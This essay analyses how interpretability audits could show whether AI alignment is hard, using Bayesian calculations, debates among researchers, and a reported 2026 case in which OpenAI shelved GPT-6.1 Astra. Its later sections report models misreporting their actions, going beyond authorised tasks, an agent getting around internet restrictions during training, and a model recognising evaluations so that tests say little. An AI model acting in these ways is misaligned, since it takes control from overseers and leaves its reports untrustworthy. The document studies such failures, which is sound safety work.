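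The open disputes Christiano had in mind are therefore hard to settle with clean audits alone. An optimist and a pessimist who agree on the detection rate will move towards each other as results come in, but if they disagree about it, each can take the same five results as support for their own view. To settle the dispute, they would have to agree beforehand on what an audit should find if the pessimist were right.

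In practice, nobody knows whether the detection rate would fall in a hard world. Suppose it is equally likely to stay at 70% or fall to 10%. The table compares this with the two cases in which people know the rate.

| Detection rate in the hard world | Easy world after no alarms | Hard world after three alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 91% | 96% |
| 70% or 10%, equally likely | 60% | 92% |
| 10% | 45% | 27% |

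In the middle row, doubt about the auditors removes most of the reassurance from five clean audits, which could mean either that there are few flaws or that the auditors can't see them. The same doubt hardly weakens the bad news from three alarms, because the alarms are themselves evidence that the auditors can find flaws.

Three alarms favour the easy world in the last row, which looks odd. If people were certain that auditors could detect almost nothing in the hard world, repeated alarms would suggest that they are not in that world. Hardly anyone should be that certain, and even a small chance that auditors can detect problems in the hard world is enough for the alarms to favour it, as one would normally expect.

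Auditors can also check an alarm by looking for a prompt that brings out the flaw, or by changing the suspicious part of the network and seeing whether the behaviour changes. If such checks cut the false-alarm rate from 5% to 1% without dismissing real flaws, each alarm would multiply the odds of the hard world by 5.4 instead of 3.8. A clean audit leaves no finding to check, so auditors can only search again, with the same tools or with others.

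Measured detection rates are a reason for caution even if detection is no less likely in the hard world. On the hardest models in *AuditBench*, agents found the planted behaviour in 22.2% of audits on average. If that rate applied in both worlds and the false alarm rate stayed at 5%, the probability of the easy world after five clean audits would be 62% instead of 91%.

### Five audits that share a blind spot

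Auditors who use the same tools tend to miss the same things. In the first calculation, each flawed model independently has a 30% chance of escaping detection. Suppose instead that training has a 30% chance of producing a kind of flaw the tools can't show, which auditors flag no more often than they flag a sound model. Otherwise, they catch 98% of flawed models. An auditor's average detection rate is still about 70%, but the misses are now correlated.

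If the audits share a blind spot, five clean results put the probability of the easy world at 70%, compared with 91% if their misses are independent. More audits of the same kind don't help, because twenty clean results lower that 70% to 56%, whereas with independent misses they would make the easy world almost certain.

This happens because twenty clean results would be surprising even in the easy world, where one model in ten is flawed and auditors sometimes flag sound models by mistake. Auditors who could see the flaws would have about a 5% chance of raising no alarm in twenty audits, compared with 36% for auditors with the blind spot. Each additional clean result therefore makes it more likely that the tools don't work on the flaws that matter, in which case the results provide no evidence about either world.

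Developers can test whether auditors miss flaws by including models with planted flaws among those being audited. If the auditors catch the planted flaws and find nothing else, that is stronger evidence that the other models are sound than it would be without the test. But the test covers only the kinds of flaws that developers think to plant, and a shared blind spot would probably involve other kinds. Using a second method that works on different principles would help more than repeating the first, provided that it doesn't miss the same flaws.

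The models may not be independent either. Developers often build several versions from one base model, and a flaw in the base could be in all of them. In the extreme case, either all five models have the flaw or none do, so five audits amount to one thorough audit of a single training run. Even if the auditors made no mistakes, finding nothing would raise the probability of the easy world only to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.4), or 69%. Finding a flaw would raise the probability of the hard world to 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.1), or 86%. Better tools can't raise either figure, because the limit is the number of separate runs.

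Auditing models from different companies would help, because they use different data and methods. But b may differ between companies, and the average could hide one developer whose training usually goes wrong. Developers also change their methods from one generation of models to the next, partly in response to audits, so a count that spans several years may describe training that nobody does any more.

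### How common, and in which models?

Choosing between two fixed worlds is easier than estimating b itself. If auditors know their error rates, they can work back from the share of audits that raise an alarm:

b = (a − f) / (d − f)

If 44 of 100 audits raise an alarm, the estimate is (0.44 − 0.05) / (0.70 − 0.05) = 0.6, with a 95% margin of error of about 15 percentage points either way. With only five audits, the margin would be more than 60 points, which is too wide to be useful.

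The share of flawed models is harder to estimate when it is small. If 2% of models are flawed, 6.3% of audits raise an alarm, compared with 5% if none are. To estimate the share within two percentage points, auditors would need roughly 1,300 independently trained models. Nobody will train that many of the largest systems for this purpose, but researchers could train that many small ones.

The estimate is only as good as the detection rate used in the formula. If 60% of models are flawed, and auditors believe they catch 70% of the flawed ones but really catch 35%, they would report that 28% of models are flawed.

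Researchers also have to decide what counts as a flaw. Anthropic gives the example of a model that plays the part of a deceptive AI. The model may only be repeating something close to a text in its training data, or deception may have become part of its concept of how an AI assistant behaves. Anthropic was working on ways to trace a model's outputs back to the training data, partly to tell these cases apart. Counting them together would make training look more dangerous than it is. If most of the flaws counted were ordinary bugs and social biases, the total might have little to do with how often models become deceptive.

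Even a good estimate for small models leaves the step to large ones. Olah had hopes for this step, which he discussed separately in the same interview. Researchers had found that a language model's average prediction error, its loss, falls in a regular way as the model grows. Roughly,

L = c · N^(−k)

where N is the number of parameters and c and k are constants. The relation is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic, and researchers had used such lines to predict how well larger models would do. Drawing on ideas from his colleague Jared Kaplan, Olah told 80,000 Hours that there might be "scaling laws for safety" too. Whether a model is aligned might depend in a regular way on its size and on how much guidance people gave it about what they want. Researchers could then estimate how safe a model would be before anyone was able to build it.

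Olah called this extremely speculative. He imagined, for example, a map with model size on one axis and the amount of human guidance on the other, and a boundary between an aligned region and an unaligned one, like the boundary between water and ice. If the share of flawed models were 2%, 4% and 8% at three small sizes, each ten times the last, continuing the doubling would predict 16% at the next size. But if the next size lay across a boundary, nearly every model might be flawed, with no sign of this in the three earlier measurements.

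He took such jumps seriously because particular abilities, such as some kinds of arithmetic, can appear suddenly as models grow, even though the overall loss falls smoothly. He suggested that the smooth curve might be the sum of many small jumps. The ability to deceive an auditor could also appear suddenly, and flaws might then become more common and harder to find at about the same model size. This was one of his reasons for looking closely inside large models as well as extrapolating from small ones.

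Anthropic later described a way to anticipate some of these jumps. Researchers would train harmful tendencies such as deception into models too weak to do damage, then measure how the tendencies vary with scale. This could show at what size a model becomes able to deceive auditors, but not how often models learn to do so when nobody trains them to, and b depends on that frequency.

### What networks learn in general

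Counting audit results treats each training run as a random sample. Researchers could also learn how hard alignment is from a general finding about what training produces, which would apply to unaudited models.

In his 2019 conversation with AI Impacts, Shah gave a reason of this kind for optimism. According to his summary, he guessed that AI systems would become more interpretable as they began to use the same concepts as people. Systems perhaps ten times as intelligent as people would probably still use concepts understandable to people, which would make them significantly easier to oversee and align. Beyond that, systems would find better concepts alien to people, and he wanted to hand the problem to the systems that people could still understand. He noted that this closely resembles Olah's curve, which he had not seen at the time.

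Shah also wrote that such considerations contributed little to his optimism. Most of it came from gaps in the arguments for AI risk and from his expectation that warning signs would appear and researchers would act on them. Later evidence that networks use alien concepts would therefore leave most of his case intact.

*Transparency and AGI safety* conjectures why networks might share human concepts. At the scales people care about, the world consists largely of separate things that combine into larger ones, so a mind that models the world efficiently might benefit from representing them separately. Stronger systems might then have more cleanly separated representations, which would be easier to read.

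The alignment researcher John Wentworth developed a more precise version in forum posts in 2020 and 2021, which he called the natural abstraction hypothesis. Take a system X and some distant part of the world Y. Most of the detail in X makes no difference to Y, so a much shorter summary S(X) can be enough to predict it:

P(Y | X) = P(Y | S(X))

To predict where a thrown ball will land, you need its position, velocity, spin and a few other properties, but not the arrangement of its atoms. Wentworth hypothesizes that everyday human concepts are mostly summaries of this kind, and that many different learning systems will arrive at roughly the same ones because the world determines which details matter.

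If this is true, one part of alignment becomes easier, because developers would have less reason to fear that a model has no concept matching what they mean, and auditors would be more likely to find concepts they recognise. But what people value may not be as natural a summary as a ball or a tree, since people disagree about what is fair far more than about where a ball will land.

The hypothesis is also about which concepts a model represents, but alignment depends on how the model uses them. A model could represent honesty exactly as people do and use the concept to work out which lies people would believe. The agents that ran past the coin in the video game CoinRun are a simple example of the gap between what a model represents and what it does.

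Shared concepts are therefore weak evidence for an easy world. Suppose networks would learn human-like concepts with probability 0.9 if alignment is easy and 0.6 if it is hard. Someone who started at 50% would move to 60% for the easy world after finding such concepts, and to 80% for the hard world after finding that powerful networks lack them. Again, the absence of these concepts would be more informative, because they are closer to being necessary for an easy world than sufficient for one.

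Universality has the same limit, since it could be true even if every network developed the same dangerous circuit. In that case, a few careful studies could reveal a problem with training in general, and researchers would not need a large sample to estimate b. But if every network represented a certain flaw in the same unreadable way, auditors would miss it in all of them.

The CoinRun result points to a more useful kind of general finding, one about a way of training. During training, "get the coin" and "go to the far right" earned the same reward, and agents often learned the second. Developers therefore have reason to expect similar flaws wherever two goals fit the training data equally well, including in models they have not built yet. The experimenters found the flaw by changing the game and watching the agents. Interpretability would add something if researchers could see which of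 two goals a network had learned before anyone found a case where they differ.

The inner optimisers that worried Gleave show why researchers should state their expectations before an audit. In the conversation with AI Impacts, Shah gave a 70% chance that AGI would be something like an inner optimiser if it arrived within 20 years and used essentially current techniques, but he was still optimistic. If researchers looked inside a capable network and found it searching for ways to reach a goal, Gleave would have said in advance that this should worry him more, while Shah had largely expected it. To change Shah's mind about how hard alignment is, they would probably have to show that the goal was the wrong one and that training had produced it in more than one network.

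## What people would do with a bad result

An estimate of alignment's difficulty has practical value only if someone would act differently because of it. A developer who plans to release the next model whatever the auditors find gains nothing from the audit, and neither does one who has already decided to stop.

Early writers considered four responses to a bad result. One was the mulligan, a second try at building the system. Olah also told 80,000 Hours that he wanted to learn how people could improve unsafe systems, so a flaw would be something to study. He and Christiano both expected findings to inform or warn other people. In a 2019 forum exchange, Shah wrote that people who notice a problem they can't solve need enough coordination to stop deploying the system.

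These responses require different evidence. A developer can decide on its own to retrain after one finding about one model. Slowing down a whole industry requires rivals to agree, and they can dismiss one company's bad model as that company's problem. They would have more reason to agree if audits at several companies showed that training often goes wrong.

### When an audit can change a decision

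Take a choice between carrying on and slowing down. Let p be the probability that alignment is hard, L the harm from carrying on if it is, C the cost of slowing down, and e the share of the harm that slowing down would prevent. Carrying on has an expected cost of pL, and slowing down has one of C + (1 − e)pL. Slowing down is therefore better when

p > C / (eL)

Suppose L is 100 and C is 20. Someone starts with even odds on the hard world and sees the results of five audits with the error rates used earlier. Their probability of being in the hard world becomes 9% if no audit raises an alarm, 38% if one does, 79% if two do and 96% if three do. The last column of the table gives the average saving, in the same units as L, from following the audits instead of making the best choice without them.

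| Share of the harm that slowing down prevents | Slow down if p is above | Alarms needed in five audits | Average saving from the audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | 1 | 3.2 |
| 50% | 40% | 2 | 4.9 |
| 25% | 80% | 3 | 0.8 |
| 20% or less | Never | No number is enough | 0 |

In the first two rows, a cautious person would slow down even without audits, so the audits help by showing when it is reasonable to carry on. In the third row, that person would carry on by default, and three alarms would change the decision. In the last row, even perfect audits are worthless, because slowing down does more harm than it could prevent. Better interpretability makes p more accurate, but e depends mostly on what other developers do and on what researchers achieve with the extra time.

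### Yudkowsky's objection

*Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, published in November 2021, is an edited transcript of an online chat from that September in which Yudkowsky answered questions from invited guests, most of them anonymous. He considered Olah exceptional for doing work that might lead to something important, but expected him to get far too little done, far too late. He predicted that when a dangerous system arrived, researchers would have an interesting picture of some pattern in layer 47, while people would need to know "okay but was the AGI plotting to kill us or not".

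This part of the objection is a forecast about interpretability tools, and it has held up fairly well. Tools such as the Jacobian lens reveal more about whether a model is plotting than a picture of layer 47 would, but they still can't rule it out.

Yudkowsky also thought that discovering a plot would not give anyone a safe system, partly because he didn't expect corrections to last. If a young AI were trained to believe that 2 + 2 = 5 in a few special contexts, then made far more capable without further training, he predicted that it would work out the right answer from the rest of its arithmetic. The general method that makes it good at sums would carry over better than the exceptions it was taught. Similarly, developers might train a weak system not to manipulate people in any way they can detect, but a much stronger one would again find manipulation useful for its goals and do it in ways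 they couldn't detect. If the result was deadly, nobody would be able to retrain it.

A guest replied that a system which seemed to follow human values was very unlikely to switch suddenly and would show signs beforehand. The guest also thought that a system useful for complex problems would need deep corrections from the start, and that these might carry over. Neither side had evidence about strong systems. But the disagreement is partly about whether a correction removes the cause of a behaviour or only hides it, and interpretability could help settle that in weaker models. If researchers could see that the old computation remained after retraining, they would have a reason to distrust the fix.

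His other reason was competition. He expected DeepMind to build AGI first and someone else to follow within about a year. If the second developer was Anthropic, he could imagine both holding back. But he expected the technology to reach Facebook's AI laboratory, hobbyists, and intelligence agencies that had stolen the code from one another within another two years. He thought a careful developer could prevent this only with an aligned system powerful enough to stop the rest, and that aligning one in the time available was too hard. When a guest suggested making the public afraid of the research, he asked what the delay would be for if everyone died at the end.

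In terms of the formula, Yudkowsky thought e was close to zero, so the accuracy of the audits hardly mattered. He qualified this in a preface to the transcript, writing that some leading people at DeepMind and Anthropic would probably rather coordinate than destroy the world, and that a catastrophe a year later was still better than an immediate one. He also said that no amount of coordination would save people without technical progress on alignment. The value of a delay therefore depends on what researchers can do with it, and a diagnosis gives them more to work on than a vague alarm.

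### Would clear evidence make people stop?

The guest who suggested public fear cited genetic engineering of humans, which he or she thought public hostility had probably slowed by more than three months. Yudkowsky replied that nobody had directed that hostility towards a good end, and that it had blocked good uses along with bad ones and driven the science into other countries. With AI, he expected officials to use fear to argue for building their own AGI first.

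In a forum discussion of *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, one reader expected other countries to intervene, with military threats if necessary, once a single group's AI began to improve very rapidly. They would act out of fear of becoming powerless, even if they had never heard of alignment. Another reader thought this overestimated how united and competent people are. Spanish conquistadors fought one another during their conquests and still won, largely because they got far more numerous native allies to fight for them. Similarly, unaligned AIs in China and the United States might each persuade the people around them that the other side's AI was worse.

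The first reader objected that the conquistadors had met societies cut off from their technology, and that getting so far ahead is harder in the modern world. But the reader conceded that people in an arms race would think less carefully about their own systems.

Historical analogies can't show which reader is right, but the second reader's scenario exposes a gap in the case for evidence. Most people in it already suspect that their own AI is unaligned and obey it because they fear the alternative more, so better proof would not stop them from obeying it. The first reader's scenario does not depend on interpretability either, since governments would be reacting to an obvious change in power. Evidence from inside a model matters most in cases between these two, where people are not yet convinced but would stop if they were.

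Amodei argued in 2025 that this was the actual situation. Nobody could detect deceitful or power-hungry thoughts in a model, so people had only theoretical arguments for the danger, which some found compelling and others laughable. He sympathised with both reactions, and said the opacity of models made it hard to rally support for dealing with the risk. On this view, a clear finding could inform the developer who made it and also persuade rivals and governments, so it could raise e as well as p.

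But Amodei put a condition on slowing down that brings him closer to Yudkowsky than his optimism suggests. He wrote that if the United States and its allies had a lead of one or two years, they could use part of it to get interpretability working before they built the most powerful systems. If the United States and China reached that point at the same time, geopolitical pressure would make any slowdown essentially impossible. He proposed export controls on chips to preserve the lead. Evidence that can persuade a developer with time to spare may not stop one that expects to lose everything by waiting, even if that developer believes it.

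Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, doubted that anyone had a workable plan for what to do once they realised that dangerous capabilities had arrived. He predicted that developers would either carry on into disaster, for example by optimising against their transparency tools, or see that they were in deep trouble, slow right down and look for a different route. In allowing for the second outcome, Soares conceded that a discovery might change what people do. But he complained that nobody had prepared for it, and he preferred to start limiting capabilities immediately.

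### Noticing a problem and solving it

How much time people have to react depends on how fast AI improves. This was central to Shah's 2019 reply to a sceptic on the forum who saw a wave of poorly justified optimism about interpretability. If AI advances gradually, Shah argued, ordinary engineering practices should be enough to make it highly reliable. Among the most obvious of these practices are interpretability tools and red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system fail. If capabilities jump suddenly, or if people want a proof that a system is safe, interpretability is unlikely to give them what they need.

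Shah's argument also requires the first serious failure to be survivable, because engineers usually learn from failures and achieve high reliability, not perfection. He suspected that Olah, Hubinger and Filan would not defend interpretability this way, so the argument is not part of Olah's case.

The demand for proof came up again in the 2021 chat. Steve Omohundro proposed hardware that would run an AI program only after checking a proof that it obeyed certain safety limits. Yudkowsky asked what the theorem would be. He said people can prove limits on the rounding errors in a network's arithmetic, but those errors are not the danger. Proving that a system won't harm anyone would first require a precise statement of what its numbers mean in the outside world. Omohundro answered that engineers already write formal descriptions of such things, for example when they specify where a robot may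 go. That works for keeping a robot indoors, but manipulation is much harder to define formally.

The forum sceptic raised a different problem, which doesn't depend on a sudden jump. Many people thought that AI on social media was making public debate worse, yet companies kept using it because they had no technical fix and faced competition. Shah called this mostly a failure of coordination. Engineering practices let people notice a problem before it becomes catastrophic, but to act on it they have to agree that it is a problem, and he doubted that people agreed that recommendation algorithms were one.

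The sceptic accepted that interpretability might help people notice misalignment, but objected to people who expected it to solve alignment, because coordination depends on strategists and policymakers correctly judging how difficult alignment is. This is one of the clearest early statements of why that judgement matters. It also implies that overconfidence in the tools could do harm, since policymakers who trust a weak audit may think alignment is easier than it is.

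Shah's distinction between fast and slow progress doesn't fully answer Yudkowsky. By 2021 Yudkowsky found it more plausible than before that AI could stay at interesting levels below superintelligence for a while, but he said it wasn't clear that this helped. Slow progress gives people time to notice a flaw, but it helps only if they use that time, and Yudkowsky doubted that they would.

### What made OpenAI stop in 2026

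A case from 2026 provides some evidence of what developers do with bad results. On 28 September, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reported that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests. It sometimes misreported what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

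These reasons all concern what the model did. Testers can catch a false report by comparing it with a record of the model's actions, and they can see an unauthorised action without knowing which features were active. The press accounts, which draw on a *Wall Street Journal* story, don't mention evidence from the model's internals. OpenAI's researchers may have looked inside the model, but the published reasons would have been enough on their own.

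OpenAI's next step resembles a mulligan, except that the company is repeating only the later training rather than starting over. According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, it will investigate the root cause, keep the same base model for future generations of GPT-6, and use reinforcement learning to reward the right behaviour. Keeping the base model is a sensible way to save work if the cause lies in the later training, but if it lies in the base model, the next version may inherit the problem.

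Interpretability could help most in the investigation. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* describes a trade-off: the model had become less likely to give up before finishing a task but more likely to act without permission. This could happen in at least two ways. The model might recognise that it lacks permission and go ahead anyway, or it might never consider whether it has permission. The unauthorised action would look the same in both cases, but the first fault is more worrying and probably needs a different fix. Rewarding good behaviour in tests could also make the next model better at recognising tests, so examining its internals again would be more useful than repeating the tests.

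OpenAI also reacted to something an agent did during training. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* reports that the agent got around internet restrictions and contacted a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run and, as Digital Trends reported, temporarily halted other training, evaluation and use of its most capable models wherever they could use tools.

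A third decision followed from a test of ability. *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, reported that GPT-6 Astra, the earlier model, had reached OpenAI's "Critical" level for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI said this required stronger safeguards during development and before release. It based the rating on additional evaluations of the model's abilities, which don't show what the model was trying to do.

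These decisions support part of the early case. A developer held back a model after a bad result, at some commercial cost, since Anthropic launched a rival model the same day, according to Asianet Newsable. The incidents also persuaded people outside the company. A Senate subcommittee scheduled a hearing on rogue AI agents, and Florida's attorney general asked a court to stop OpenAI from going ahead with new models without outside checks. Engadget quotes OpenAI as writing that the industry had not solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer.

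Amodei had expected clear evidence to rally support, and to some extent it did. But the evidence came from agents that broke into other people's systems, and nobody had to look inside a network to see that. It is also too early to tell whether the reaction will last. Yudkowsky's doubts were about the long, industry-wide halt that would be necessary if alignment were very hard, and shelving one release and pausing some training is a much smaller sacrifice.

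None of this tests what developers would do if a model behaved well and only its internals looked bad. That case is becoming more relevant. On releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI described it as better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. OpenAI acknowledges in the system card that Astra's awareness of being tested limits what the alignment evaluations can show.

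Transformer reported that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator with early access, concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence either way, because the model so often recognised that it was being evaluated. Astra mentioned being evaluated in its written reasoning much more often than Sol did. Because Astra wrote down less of its reasoning overall, it may have recognised tests more often than those mentions show.

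Behavioural tests can therefore still give developers a reason to stop, but they are becoming weaker grounds for going ahead. An interpretability finding would add most to the case for release. Developers could suppress a model's awareness of the test, as Anthropic did with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and see whether its behaviour gets worse. For the result to affect a release, they would have to decide beforehand how large a decline they would accept, and be willing to hold back a model that had passed every other test.
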